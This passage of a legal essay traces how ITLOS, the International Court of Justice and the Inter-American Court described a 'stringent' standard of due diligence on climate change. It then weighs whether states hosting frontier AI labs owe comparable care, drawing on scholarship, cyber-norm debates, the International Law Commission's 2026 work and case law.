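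The Tribunal listed the main grounds in paragraphs 207 to 213. It gave particular weight to the science and regarded the IPCC's reports as the best available. It also referred to international rules and standards on climate change and to the state's means and capabilities. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction, because states must apply the precautionary approach.

Participants disagreed most about how far science should determine the measures states must take. Some argued that states must, at a minimum, take all measures objectively necessary to keep warming within 1.5°C of pre-industrial levels. Others replied that this would turn a scientific finding into a legal obligation and ignore everything else a state has to weigh. The Tribunal said that science plays a "crucial role" but does not by itself determine the content of the measures.

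Suppose a government adopts an emissions law that its own advisers consider inconsistent with the 1.5°C goal. On the Tribunal's reasoning, the law would not automatically breach Article 194, since the goal is one factor among several. But the government would have to justify the shortfall with something more than its parliament's view that the law was sufficient, such as a lack of money or technology. A rich state would struggle to do so.

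### Why complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough

According to Climate Home News, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia argued that the Paris Agreement already contained the rules needed to address climate change and comply with the Convention. The European Union said that the Tribunal should not impose "more stringent obligations than those already agreed". Some participants presented the Agreement as *lex specialis*, a specific rule that takes priority over a general one.

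In paragraph 223, ITLOS rejected the argument that a state satisfies Article 194 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea simply by complying with the Paris Agreement. The two treaties contain separate obligations, and the Agreement does not supersede the Convention. The Tribunal accepted that the Agreement's temperature goal and timetable help to show which measures are necessary, but noted that the Agreement lets each party determine its own contribution and does not require any party to cut emissions to a specific level by a mandatory date. It added that even if the Agreement were partly *lex specialis*, states would have to apply it in a way that did not frustrate the Convention's goal of protecting the sea.

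The holding prevents states from using a specialised agreement with modest commitments to narrow a general duty. Its practical effect is harder to assess because the Tribunal did not specify what a state that fully complied with the Paris Agreement would still have to do. In paragraph 223, it said only that the state must take all necessary measures, including measures to reduce emissions.

### Why the Tribunal called the standard stringent

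In paragraph 239, ITLOS repeated the Chamber's 2011 view that the standard rises with the risk. It added that urgency also affects the standard, and explained that risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

Many participants wanted a high standard for greenhouse gases. Some argued that "best efforts", the traditional description of an obligation of conduct, was too weak, and that climate change called for the strictest diligence. The Tribunal did not go that far and kept "best efforts" to describe the obligation, but it held in paragraph 241 that the standard "needs to be stringent".

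The Tribunal gave the danger as its reason for the stringent standard. The science showed that emissions pose a high risk to the marine environment, because the harm is both foreseeable and severe. The IPCC had found that the risks escalate with every increment of warming, and scientists broadly agreed that warming of more than 1.5°C would have severe consequences for the sea. In its conclusion in paragraph 243, the Tribunal also mentioned that the harm could be irreversible.

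The standard is stringent for every party to the Convention. The steps each party must take to meet it may vary with its capabilities and resources, but even a state with few resources must do whatever it can.

The Tribunal applied the same standard to Article 192, the general obligation to protect and preserve the marine environment. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) reproduces the operative clauses, under which the obligation covers any type of harm or threat, requires states to anticipate risks, and may call for them to restore damaged habitats.

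This explains why the standard is high, but not how high. Lawyers have since tried to interpret the term, including Cheigh (2024) in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*.

### A still stricter standard for pollution that crosses borders

Article 194(2) closely resembles the customary duty to prevent. It requires states to take all measures necessary to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage other states by pollution, and that pollution does not spread beyond the areas where they exercise sovereign rights. ITLOS observed that the obligation about spreading is more demanding than the customary duty as usually stated, because it covers likely as well as actual damage.

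Some participants objected that this paragraph could not sensibly apply to greenhouse gases. A state can stop an oil slick from drifting abroad, but carbon dioxide from its territory spreads worldwide and stays in the atmosphere for decades. The Tribunal acknowledged that it would be difficult to show how one state's emissions had damaged another. But it regarded this as a problem of proving causation in a particular claim, and saw no convincing reason why the obligation should not apply.

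Participants also argued that a state meeting its obligation under the first paragraph would automatically meet the one under the second. The Tribunal replied that the second paragraph would then have no legal effect as applied to greenhouse gases.

It then said, in paragraphs 256 and 258, that the standard for cross-border pollution "can be even more stringent". The operative clause, paragraph 441, also uses the cautious "can be". The only reason the judges gave was "the nature of transboundary pollution". They did not explain further, but they may have been thinking that people across a border cannot vote out the government that licensed the polluter or appeal to its regulators.

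This stricter standard is difficult to apply to climate change. Greenhouse gases from any country mix in the atmosphere and affect every other country, so it is hard to think of emissions that would fall under the first paragraph but not the second. If the stricter standard always applied to cross-border pollution, it would apply to practically all emissions and the lower standard would have little use. The words "can be" avoid that result, but they leave governments unsure which standard a court would apply. The distinction makes more sense for ordinary pollution, such as sewage that may stay in a state's own coastal waters or drift into a neighbour's.

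In paragraph 257, the Tribunal said that judges determine the content of due diligence objectively and that the obligation can be "highly demanding". It rejected the view, which governments sometimes take, that due diligence is a soft obligation that leaves most decisions to them.

### The International Court of Justice moves the standard into customary law

The ITLOS opinion interprets a treaty, and its findings concern that treaty's parties. The United Nations General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice a broader question, about states' obligations under international law as a whole. The Court answered on 23 July 2025. It briefly explained in paragraphs 133 to 138 why it applied the customary duty to climate change and called the standard stringent, and it discussed the elements of due diligence in more detail in paragraphs 280 to 300.

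The Court first considered whether the duty to prevent applies to climate change at all. Most participants said it does, relying on the general nature of the no-harm rule in Corfu Channel. Others said the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another, like the harm in the Court's earlier cases. They argued that climate change is different because it is global and results from accumulated emissions from many places.

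In paragraph 134 the Court rejected the narrower view. It relied on its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which describes a general obligation to respect the environment of other states "or of areas beyond national control". The Court reasoned that if the duty protects areas that belong to no state, it cannot be limited to direct cross-border harm and must extend to global environmental concerns. This reasoning is sound for areas such as the high seas, but it does not fully answer the argument about accumulation, since a single state can pollute the high seas on its own. The Court answered that argument elsewhere, holding that the duty applies even though the conduct behind climate change is diffuse and varied.

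Paragraph 135 describes the duty as one of due diligence and combines two earlier judgments, Pulp Mills and Bosnia Genocide. From Bosnia Genocide, the Court quoted the obligation to employ "all means reasonably available", replacing the references to genocide with the word "harm" in square brackets. The Court had declined in that 2007 judgment to set a general rule for every duty to prevent, but in 2025 it applied the same test to environmental harm, so a lawyer who applies the test to a polluting factory no longer has to rely on analogy alone.

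### A general standard for a whole class of risk

The Bosnia Genocide test was also an obstacle, because judges apply it *in concreto*, to the facts of a particular case, and an advisory opinion has no such facts. If diligence depended entirely on the facts of each case, the Court could have said little more than that states must be reasonable.

In paragraph 137 the International Court of Justice held that a case-by-case assessment does not rule out a standard "at a general level". Such a standard may depend on the overall character of the risk and the part of the environment at risk. Judges can therefore decide how strict diligence must be for a whole class of risk before they apply the standard to individual states. The Seabed Disputes Chamber had done something similar when it ranked the stages of mining, but it did not explain why a court may do so.

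The Court then reasoned that climate change calls for a general standard because the risk of significant harm to the climate system is "indisputably established", universal and urgent. All states contribute to the risk, though to very different degrees, and it threatens all of them. The Court made the general standard subject to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, under which all states must act on climate change but need not all do the same.

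In paragraph 138, the Court concluded that "under these circumstances" the standard of due diligence for preventing significant harm to the climate system is stringent. It recalled that due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing rules, and said that climate change requires "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention". In Pulp Mills, which concerned the regulation of a river, the Court had required only "a certain level of vigilance". By 2025 it was asking more of governments, both in the measures they adopt and in how closely they monitor compliance.

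The phrase "under these circumstances" does not specify which circumstances mattered. The Court had just mentioned the certainty of the risk, its universality and its urgency, but did not say whether a danger must have all three for the same standard to apply. Later in the opinion it gave the seriousness of the threat as the reason, which is closer to what ITLOS had said. A state would emphasise paragraph 137 to confine the stringent standard to climate change, or seriousness to extend it to another grave danger.

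The authority for the word "stringent" is also weaker than one might expect. The Court supported a statement about customary law by citing several paragraphs of the ITLOS opinion that interpret a treaty. It did not survey what level of diligence states practise or accept as law. This weakness matters less because ITLOS had itself noted how closely Article 194 resembles the customary duty, and because the idea that care increases with risk was much older than either opinion. The Court did not adopt the Tribunal's "even more stringent" grade in paragraph 138.

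### What the word changed for national climate plans

The International Court of Justice applied the standard to national climate plans. The Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare and communicate a plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", and to submit a new one every five years. Some states told the Court that the content of these plans was "self-defined" or a matter for their discretion. On that view, a government that filed an unambitious plan on time had done everything the Agreement required.

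The Court disagreed, beginning with the text. Article 4(2), which creates the obligation to prepare a plan, does not specify the plan's content, but under Article 4(3) each new plan "will" go beyond the previous one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a binding obligation, and some participants regarded Article 4(3) as mere encouragement. The Court read "will" as prescriptive, so each plan must be more demanding than the last, and the level of ambition is not entirely up to the party.

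The Court also concluded that states' ambition must be directed at limiting warming to 1.5°C, which it found is now the primary temperature goal. The Paris Agreement refers to holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. At their conferences in 2021 and 2023, the parties resolved to pursue the lower figure, and the Court treated those decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. According to the 2023 decision, limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019. The parties acknowledged in the same decision that they were not on track.

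The Court also found support in the Agreement's transparency rules. Parties must supply enough information for others to understand their plans and account for those plans accurately. The Court said these rules would be meaningless if every party could put whatever it liked in its plan.

In paragraphs 245 and 246 the Court added due diligence to this reading of the treaty. It held that the parties' discretion is limited and that they must ensure that their plans, taken together, are capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Because climate change is a serious threat, the standard of diligence in preparing a plan is stringent. The Court came closest to defining "stringent" when it said that each party "has to do its utmost" to ensure that its plan represents its highest possible ambition.

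The word "stringent" accounts for only part of this result. "Highest possible ambition" comes from the Agreement, and the Court could probably have rejected complete discretion on the text alone. The Seabed Disputes Chamber had already used "the utmost" in 2011 to describe due diligence in general. The stringent standard affected how closely a court may examine a plan. A government has to explain why it could not do more, whereas under a looser standard it might have met its obligation by showing that its plan was a reasonable step forward.

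The requirement that the plans be sufficient "when taken together" is harder to apply because no government controls the total. If the plans add up to 2.5°C of warming, the collective effort has failed, but that does not show which states are at fault. The Court came closest to an individual test in paragraph 242, where it said that a party's plan must be capable of making "an adequate contribution" to the temperature goal. It gave no formula for dividing the effort, and said that the standard for each plan varies with factors such as a state's past emissions and level of development. A plan that falls far short would be open to challenge, but a court would find it much harder to judge one that is arguably adequate.

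### Carrying out the plans

A state could write an ambitious plan and then ignore it, so Article 4(2) also says that parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving their plans. Mitigation measures reduce emissions or absorb more of them. The International Court of Justice held that this provision binds every party as an obligation of conduct, although some participants had denied that it was legally binding.

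A state must therefore make its best efforts, act proactively, and adopt measures "reasonably capable of achieving" the plan. The Court again called the standard stringent, this time because the IPCC had found that the risks increase with every increment of warming. The obligation also covers what a state does about private companies. The Court repeated the ITLOS remark that due diligence is particularly relevant where private parties carry out most of the activities, and said a state's measures may include a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement.

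Even under a stringent standard, the Court referred to both reasonableness and utmost effort. The Seabed Disputes Chamber had done the same in 2011 without reconciling the two. In the climate opinion, they have at least partly different roles. "Utmost" describes how ambitious a government's plan must be, and "reasonably capable" describes the measures it then chooses. A court will not find a breach merely because one of those measures turned out less effective than a reasonable person would have expected.

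The Court required due diligence and best efforts for adaptation too, but it did not call that standard "stringent" or explain why it left the word out. Adaptation means preparing for the effects of warming, for example with early warning systems and weatherproof buildings. It mostly protects a state's own people, whereas cutting emissions also protects everyone else, so the stricter wording appears where other states have most at stake.

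The opinion also qualifies ITLOS's holding that complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough to satisfy the Convention. The Court agreed that the climate treaties do not displace other rules of international law, but it said that a state's compliance with them suggests that it substantially complies with its customary duties to prevent harm and to cooperate. The difference is smaller than it looks, because ITLOS had assumed that each party determines its own contribution, while the Court first read demanding requirements into the Agreement and only then treated compliance as a sign that a state meets its customary duties. A state outside the climate treaties may also fulfil its customary duties if its cooperation with the parties is equivalent to that of a party, but it has the burden of showing that its policies and practices conform to those duties.

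### "Enhanced due diligence" in the Inter-American Court

Chile and Colombia had put similar questions to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court adopted Advisory Opinion 32/25, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July, less than three weeks before the International Court of Justice gave its own opinion. The Inter-American Court required states to act with "enhanced due diligence" in what it called a climate emergency. Celorio (2025) writes in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* that the court made history by establishing this standard.

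ITLOS and the International Court of Justice were mainly concerned with states' duties to protect the environment, while the Inter-American Court took as its legal basis the obligation to guarantee human rights, which includes preventing violations. It described the climate emergency in terms of the urgency of effective action, the severity of the impacts and the complexity of the response. If an act in one state's territory damages the environment elsewhere and infringes people's rights there, the court treats those people as being under the first state's jurisdiction, so that state's obligation can extend to them.

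The court was also more specific about what the raised standard involves. It listed, among other things:

- a thorough and detailed assessment of the risks
- ambitious preventive measures to avoid the worst climate scenarios
- use of the best available science
- permanent monitoring of the effects of the measures adopted
- transparency and accountability about what the state is doing
- regulation and supervision of companies' own due diligence

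Several items on this list also appear in the other two opinions as parts of ordinary due diligence. The standard seems to be "enhanced" mostly by its adjectives, since the assessment must be thorough and the preventive measures ambitious. Still, a government would learn more about how to comply from the list than from the word "stringent" alone.

Unlike the other two courts, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a peremptory prohibition (one from which no state may depart) on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment. It reasoned that other fundamental rights would be unenforceable on an uninhabitable planet. This rule prohibits certain conduct, so it differs from even a strict duty to take care.

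The African Court may issue a further opinion on climate change. A request was pending before it by August 2026, according to IGSD's textbook supplement, *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

### The wording from 2010 to 2025

The courts' language became stricter across these decisions, although the subject also changed from a single pulp mill to the global climate. The table lists the decisions by date, with separate rows for the two standards ITLOS set under Article 194.

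| Decision | Trigger | Wording of the standard | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp Mills (2010) | Activities in a state's territory that could significantly damage another state's environment | "all the means at its disposal"; "a certain level of vigilance" | The customary duty to prevent and the 1975 river treaty; no scale of risk |
| Seabed opinion (2011) | Mining of the international seabed by a company that the state sponsors | "more severe for the riskier activities" | Some stages of mining are riskier than others |
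| ITLOS, Article 194(1) (2024) | Greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the sea | "stringent" | High risks of serious and irreversible harm |
| ITLOS, Article 194(2) (2024) | Emissions that damage other states or spread beyond the state's own areas | "can be even more stringent" | The nature of cross-border pollution |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights (May 2025) | Threats to human rights from the climate emergency | "enhanced due diligence" | An emergency that is urgent, severe and complex |
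| International Court of Justice (July 2025) | Risk of significant harm to the climate system | "stringent"; "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention" | A risk that is indisputably established, universal, urgent and serious |

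## Three views of what the stringent standard means for AI

No international court has yet ruled on whether a state must control the risks from AI companies on its territory, and lawyers draw different conclusions from the existing decisions. Some hold that the care a state owes rises with the danger throughout international law, so a state that hosts a frontier AI lab already owes more than ordinary diligence. Others confine the stringent standard to climate change and the environment, where governments have agreed on the science and set themselves goals. Sceptics think that "stringent" makes little difference in any field, because courts leave governments wide room to choose their measures.

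Few of these lawyers had frontier AI labs in mind. Much of the argument comes from writing about cyber operations, military AI and greenhouse gases, and some parts apply to AI labs better than others.

### The case that care rises with danger in every field

In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that international law already obliges states to take care over the design, development and deployment of AI. Their premise is that international obligations are "technology-neutral", so a rule against harming other states applies whatever tool causes the harm. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, have accepted this for at least one kind of AI by agreeing that international law governs lethal autonomous weapons.

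Several rules also oblige states to protect other states and individuals from harm, regardless of who causes it, and due diligence is the standard of conduct attached to those rules. The two authors call the resulting set of duties a "patchwork". In their view, these duties already cover AI, so states owe care over it without a new treaty. They think the duties may require measures including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation.

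The chapter dates from July 2021, almost three years before ITLOS called any standard of diligence "stringent". It therefore supports a duty of care over AI but does not by itself support a stricter one. To argue for a stricter duty, a lawyer has to add the sliding scale from the 2011 Seabed opinion and the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary. On that scale, a government would owe little special care over a company that makes translation software, and a great deal over one whose model could help someone build a biological weapon.

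The history of due diligence helps this argument. *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings's (2024) proposal that the Commission take up the subject, traces the obligation to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality and on the protection of foreigners and their property. It was applied to pollution only later, so it is not limited to environmental law.

### What each legal basis can carry

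Coco and de Souza Dias had earlier made the patchwork argument for cyber operations in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021). In their view, the debate had become "all-or-nothing": either states had agreed on a special due diligence rule for cyberspace, or they had no duty there at all. They asked instead which existing duties protect states and people from harm online, and found four sets. These differ greatly in how useful they are against a state that hosts an AI lab.

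The Corfu Channel principle covers the widest range of harm. It forbids a state to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It does not require physical damage, and it applies even if private persons do the harm. Coco and Dias extend it to acts that a state should have known about. Their example is foreign actors who exploited social media platforms' recommendation algorithms to spread disinformation about elections and COVID-19 treatments. In their view, such operations undermined the targeted states' right to be free from intervention.

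The principle applies only if the act infringes some right of another state, and lawyers have not settled which rights count. Ridings (2025) raised this with the Council of Europe's legal advisers as an open question about due diligence. A criminal gang that uses an AI model to rob a foreign company harms the company, but it is less clear which right of the company's state it violates.

The principle's territorial requirement is also a problem. If the gang uses a model that runs in a data centre in the host state, it is using that state's territory, but if it has downloaded the model and runs it at home, only the training and release took place in the host state. The principle is therefore most useful for requiring a government to stop misuse that it knows of or ought to know of, and gives weaker support to a duty to test a model before anyone has misused it.

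The no-harm rule fits that situation better. It applies to lawful activities, addresses foreseeable harm before it occurs, and requires states to assess risks in advance. Coco and de Souza Dias describe it as covering significant harm to persons and property as well as the environment. The sliding scale of care also developed under this rule.

In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta notes that the usual definition of cross-border harm requires "physical consequences", which limits its use against harm that AI does through computer networks. The customary duty may extend further, but a lawyer would have to prove it. Even the narrow definition would probably cover a power station failure caused by a cyberattack, but it probably would not cover a wave of fraud.

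Human rights law obliges a state to protect people within its jurisdiction, which helps the host state's own residents more than people abroad. The Inter-American Court has extended jurisdiction to people abroad who are harmed by pollution from a state's territory. The European Court of Human Rights refused a similar extension for climate change in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), in which young people in Portugal sued Portugal and 32 other states. The United States, home of several of the leading labs, has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, so a foreign victim of an American model could not rely on the Inter-American Court's reading of that treaty to establish a breach by the United States.

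The last set of duties comes from humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. States must ensure respect for that law and take precautions against the effects of attacks. These duties matter a good deal for military AI but have little bearing on a commercial lab in peacetime.

The claim against host states therefore depends mostly on the no-harm rule, with Corfu Channel in support where the damage is not physical.

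### Replies from the primary rule and the black box

One reply is that a duty over AI does not follow directly from the principle that care rises with danger. According to McDonald (2019), then an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, a rule of international law may include a requirement of diligence, but whether it does depends on the content of that rule, which lawyers call the primary rule.

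Coco and Dias could accept most of this, since they too treat due diligence as a standard attached to other obligations. But on this view, a risk does not create a duty by itself, however large it is. A lawyer must first show that a primary rule covers the harm in question, and only then does the gravity of the danger affect how much care the state owes.

Gupta thinks existing law is adequate for today's AI systems, but he raises another difficulty. A state might plead that it made its best efforts and that nobody could have foreseen what the system did, because even its developers cannot fully explain how it reaches its outputs. It might also invoke force majeure, the excuse for an unforeseen or irresistible event beyond its control. Gupta thinks such a plea would probably succeed, although the state would at least have to show that it had some domestic regulation.

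That seems too generous to the state. A government may be unable to predict a particular output and still know that the system is unpredictable. Under the 2011 Seabed opinion, it would still have to take plausible signs of danger seriously. The black-box defence should work for a government that studied the risk, made sensible rules and was then surprised, but not for one that gave ignorance as its reason for making no rules.

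### The case for keeping stringency within climate law

The narrower reading starts from the evidence before the courts. When the International Court of Justice called the standard stringent in 2025, it could rely on decades of assessments by a scientific body whose findings governments accept. The court described the risk to the climate system as "indisputably established". Nobody could yet say that about the worst harms people fear from AI, and governments have not agreed to treat any equivalent body's reports as authoritative for this purpose.

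Climate law also gives judges agreed targets for measuring a state's effort. In *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the law professor Christina Voigt writes that the Paris Agreement's standards are largely the benchmark for states' conduct on climate change under other treaties and customary law too. Her account shows how much the stringent standard depends on a temperature goal and a timetable, though she does not argue that stringency belongs only to climate law. Without that goal and timetable, a court would have to decide how much effort is enough with no agreed figure.

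AI has no such figure. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the closest thing to a general treaty on the subject, requires its parties to keep activities within the lifecycle of AI systems consistent with their human rights obligations. As Gupta points out, it contains exceptions for national defence and national security. A judge could conclude from it that governments ought to have measures, but not how demanding those measures must be.

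The wording of the duty also suggests that it is limited to environmental harm. In Pulp Mills the Court referred to damage to another state's environment, and in 2025 to harm to the climate system and other parts of the environment. A state that hosts AI labs could accept both decisions in full and point out that neither mentions fraud, disinformation or attacks on computers.

### What states have accepted in cyberspace

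Much of the harm from AI would travel through computer networks, so states' positions on cyber operations are the best available test of whether they accept due diligence outside environmental law. Those positions offer little support for a binding duty.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts that use information technology. The language is close to Corfu Channel, but the experts presented it as a voluntary, non-binding norm. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, instead says that customary law already contains such a rule where an operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for it.

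States disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. Coco and de Souza Dias list Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as states that have expressed scepticism, New Zealand less clearly than the others. The United Kingdom is itself a host state, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Finland, France and the Netherlands, by contrast, have referred to due diligence in cyberspace as both a principle and an obligation. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Union called on every country to exercise due diligence against people carrying out malicious cyber operations from its territory.

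A later group of United Nations experts spelled out the norm in 2021. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains that a state has the relevant knowledge if it is aware of the wrongful act or has received notice of it in good faith. The state should then take appropriate and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the act, but it has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. UNIDIR reported in June 2026 that states still disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace, what conduct and knowledge it requires, and how serious the harm must be. Digital Watch reported that, at the end of a separate five-year United Nations process on cyber security, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that the draft text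 did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence.

A rule becomes customary international law only if states accept it as law. If governments will not agree that they must stop a cyberattack they already know about, they can hardly have accepted a stringent duty to anticipate what an AI model might do.

Coco and de Souza Dias reply that international law applies to cyberspace by default unless states have made a rule to the contrary, so the lack of agreement on a special cyber rule leaves the older general duties in place. This is a good answer to the claim that cyberspace is a legal vacuum, but it is weaker on what the older duties require there, because states that call the same conduct voluntary also show how they understand those duties. Their reluctance counts most against a duty to prevent misuse that does no physical damage, and less where an AI accident could kill people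 or destroy property across a border, since that resembles the cases from which the no-harm rule grew.

### The International Law Commission's debate in 2026

The Commission may eventually settle some of this. In May 2025 it added "due diligence in international law" to its programme and made Ridings Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares drafts on a topic for the others to debate. Her first report (A/CN.4/792), dated 4 March 2026, surveys the material available since the late nineteenth century and the questions to examine, according to the Commission's guide to the topic. According to UNIDIR, Ridings acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. She proposes to look for elements common to general international law and its special fields, potentially including the use of information technology.

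Her colleagues debated the report that summer. On 6 July, Oyarzábal (2026) urged caution in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*. He said the Commission would be tempted to use environmental and climate law as a template for everything else because they have produced the most detailed practice on due diligence. He wanted a comparison of different fields first, to find out which elements they share and which are too closely tied to one field. Otherwise, the Commission might end up with principles that could move into general law "only through distortion". The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had set up a study group on due diligence but discontinued it because the group lacked a workable method for comparing fields.

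Oyarzábal also suggested separating three ideas that courts and states often conflate. The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation. The prevention principle would elaborate that rule in environmental law, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement of an impact assessment. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied.

Applied to AI, this scheme would leave host states with a duty under the no-harm rule but would not automatically bring in the tools of environmental law. Requiring a formal impact assessment before a lab trained a new model would take an argument beyond Pulp Mills. Even if environmental law's version did not apply, diligence itself would probably require some kind of prior assessment, because a government cannot take reasonable care over a danger it has never examined.

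Oyarzábal objects to copying environmental rules without checking whether they fit, but elsewhere he gives some support to those who favour a general standard. He thinks the Commission should examine more closely what a state "ought to have known", and that technological capability raises the threshold, citing climate change and cyberspace. He also doubts that a strictly territorial approach to due diligence suits dangers that spread through networks.

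The best reply to the narrow reading is that the Court itself borrowed the Bosnia Genocide test for its climate opinion. Supporters of a broader reading can reasonably argue that the test could also apply to AI. The reasons the courts gave for raising the standard, chiefly the likelihood, severity and urgency of the harm, are not specific to the environment.

This reply shows that a court could extend the stringent standard, but not that the two climate opinions already did. A court hearing an AI case would need to make its own finding about the danger.

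States have had a first opportunity to respond to the International Law Commission's draft chapter on due diligence. The UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* records four meetings of the committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, between 26 and 28 October 2026 on the Commission's work of the past two years, including that chapter. The Commission has not yet adopted a final text that either side could cite.

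### Whether "stringent" adds anything at all

A more thorough sceptic would say that the word "stringent", which both sides are arguing over, adds little. Ridings herself told the Council of Europe's lawyers that there is "no explanation" of what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not. EJIL: Talk! calls stringent due diligence a "nebulous metric" that could reach too far or not far enough, and notes that ITLOS did not say who has the authority to decide what precaution requires. On this view, a government that hosts AI labs has little to fear from the word, whichever fields it applies to.

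Cheigh proposes two readings of "stringent." The first draws on the precautionary approach, so a state must take all necessary measures even if the evidence about the probability and severity of harm is insufficient. The second draws on the Commission's 2001 Articles, which apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, so a state must prevent harm even from a lawful business.

Both readings describe real obligations that would suit AI, a lawful industry with uncertain risks. But neither identifies anything that stringency adds, so Cheigh's attempt supports the sceptics. The Seabed Disputes Chamber had already made precaution part of ordinary due diligence in 2011, and the 2001 Articles covered lawful activities from the start.

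Voigt gives the strongest answer to them. She concludes that "nothing short of the utmost effort" by each state would satisfy its duty, and that governments can no longer use their discretion as an excuse. She supports this by listing factors the courts have used, including appropriate measures, scientific information, international standards, a state's capabilities, the risk and its urgency, precaution, prior assessment and consultation with other states. A court can use such a list to examine a government's conduct point by point.

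Voigt was lead counsel for the International Union for Conservation of Nature in all three climate proceedings, so she had argued for a demanding standard before she described one. Her list of factors refutes the old complaint that due diligence is too vague to apply, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that "stringent" adds little, because most of the factors apply to diligence of any strictness. A judge can use them to decide what to examine, but they leave open how much to expect of the state. She also accepts that the test remains what is reasonable in a state's own circumstances, and governments usually get their leeway from that test.

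The factors are also difficult to combine. If a court required all of them, a state that controlled its AI labs tightly through executive orders might fail because it had not passed a statute. If any one were enough, almost every government would pass. The sensible course is to treat them as indications and judge the state's effort as a whole, but that makes the outcome harder to predict, and the word "stringent" helps only a little.

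### What states have actually lost for

The sceptics' claim can also be tested against court rulings. If courts find against states only when they have done nothing or skipped a procedure, a government with modest rules for its AI labs is fairly safe, however strong the language of the opinions.

In several of the clearest defeats, the state had indeed done nothing, or something worse. Serbia was found in breach of its duty to prevent genocide in *Bosnia Genocide* after failing to show that it had taken any initiative to stop the killings at Srebrenica. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for the conduct of its own troops and for a lack of vigilance over other armed groups in Ituri, a Congolese district it occupied. An occupying power has special duties to keep order, so the case is only a loose precedent for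 a government that regulates companies at home.

The *South China Sea* arbitration (2016) is a closer case. Chinese fishing crews had taken endangered giant clams and other protected species from reefs in disputed waters, and the Philippines brought a claim under the law of the sea convention. China had a wildlife protection law, but the tribunal found no evidence that China had enforced it against these crews, and Chinese government ships had once protected the boats, in 2012. The tribunal held that China had breached its duty to protect the marine environment. A statute is thus no defence if officials do not apply it to the people doing the damage. The tribunal declined to find a breach over fishing with dynamite and cyanide, because the evidence was thin.

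States have also lost for leaving out a procedural step. Uruguay did in Pulp Mills, and Costa Rica did in 2015, over a road it had built beside the San Juan River on its border with Nicaragua. Costa Rica had not assessed the road's environmental effects before work began, and argued that an emergency excused it. The Court rejected that argument and found a breach. Nicaragua also claimed that Costa Rica had breached the duty to prevent harm, but that claim failed because Nicaragua could not prove that sediment from the road had caused significant harm. As in Pulp Mills, the main remedy was a declaration.

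These cases suggest that a host state would be most exposed if it had never assessed the dangers of frontier AI or did not enforce its own rules. They are less useful to a neighbour who complains that the host's rules are enforced but too weak.

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), usually called KlimaSeniors, is the main exception. An association of older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change. Switzerland had climate legislation and targets for reducing emissions, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life. It cited serious gaps in the legislation, the lack of a carbon budget or similar limit on national emissions, and Switzerland's failure to meet its earlier target.

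The European Court left states considerable freedom in how they cut emissions but much less in whether to commit to adequate goals. It assessed Switzerland's conduct as a whole, so a shortcoming in one respect would not necessarily have been a breach. The ruling counts against the claim that states lose only for inaction or for failing to follow procedure, because a state can also lose for doing too little, at least in a human rights court whose judgments bind it.

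The court could reach that result partly because it had figures for Switzerland's emissions, which it could compare with the country's target and remaining carbon budget. A court reviewing AI policy would at present find it much harder to measure a government's shortfall. The easiest benchmark would probably be the government's own commitments. If a state had promised to test the most capable models before release and then allowed several to be released untested, a judge could find fault without first deciding how much AI risk is acceptable.

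All the judgments between states in this record came before 2024, so none of them tests the word "stringent". The European Court decided *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* in October 2025, three months after the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. Norway had licensed oil and gas exploration in the Barents Sea without fully assessing the climate effects of burning the fuel. The court accepted that the assessment had been incomplete but found no violation, because Norway could still examine those effects before it approved production. So even after the opinion, a state could postpone part of an assessment if it kept a real opportunity to carry it out before the greater danger arose.

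The cases support the sceptics' view that courts seldom tell a government exactly how much regulation is enough. But governments have lost cases over missing assessments, unenforced laws and inadequate targets, and a stringent standard gives courts more reason to ask for evidence on each. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the standard poses no legal risk to governments.

### Established danger and capacity

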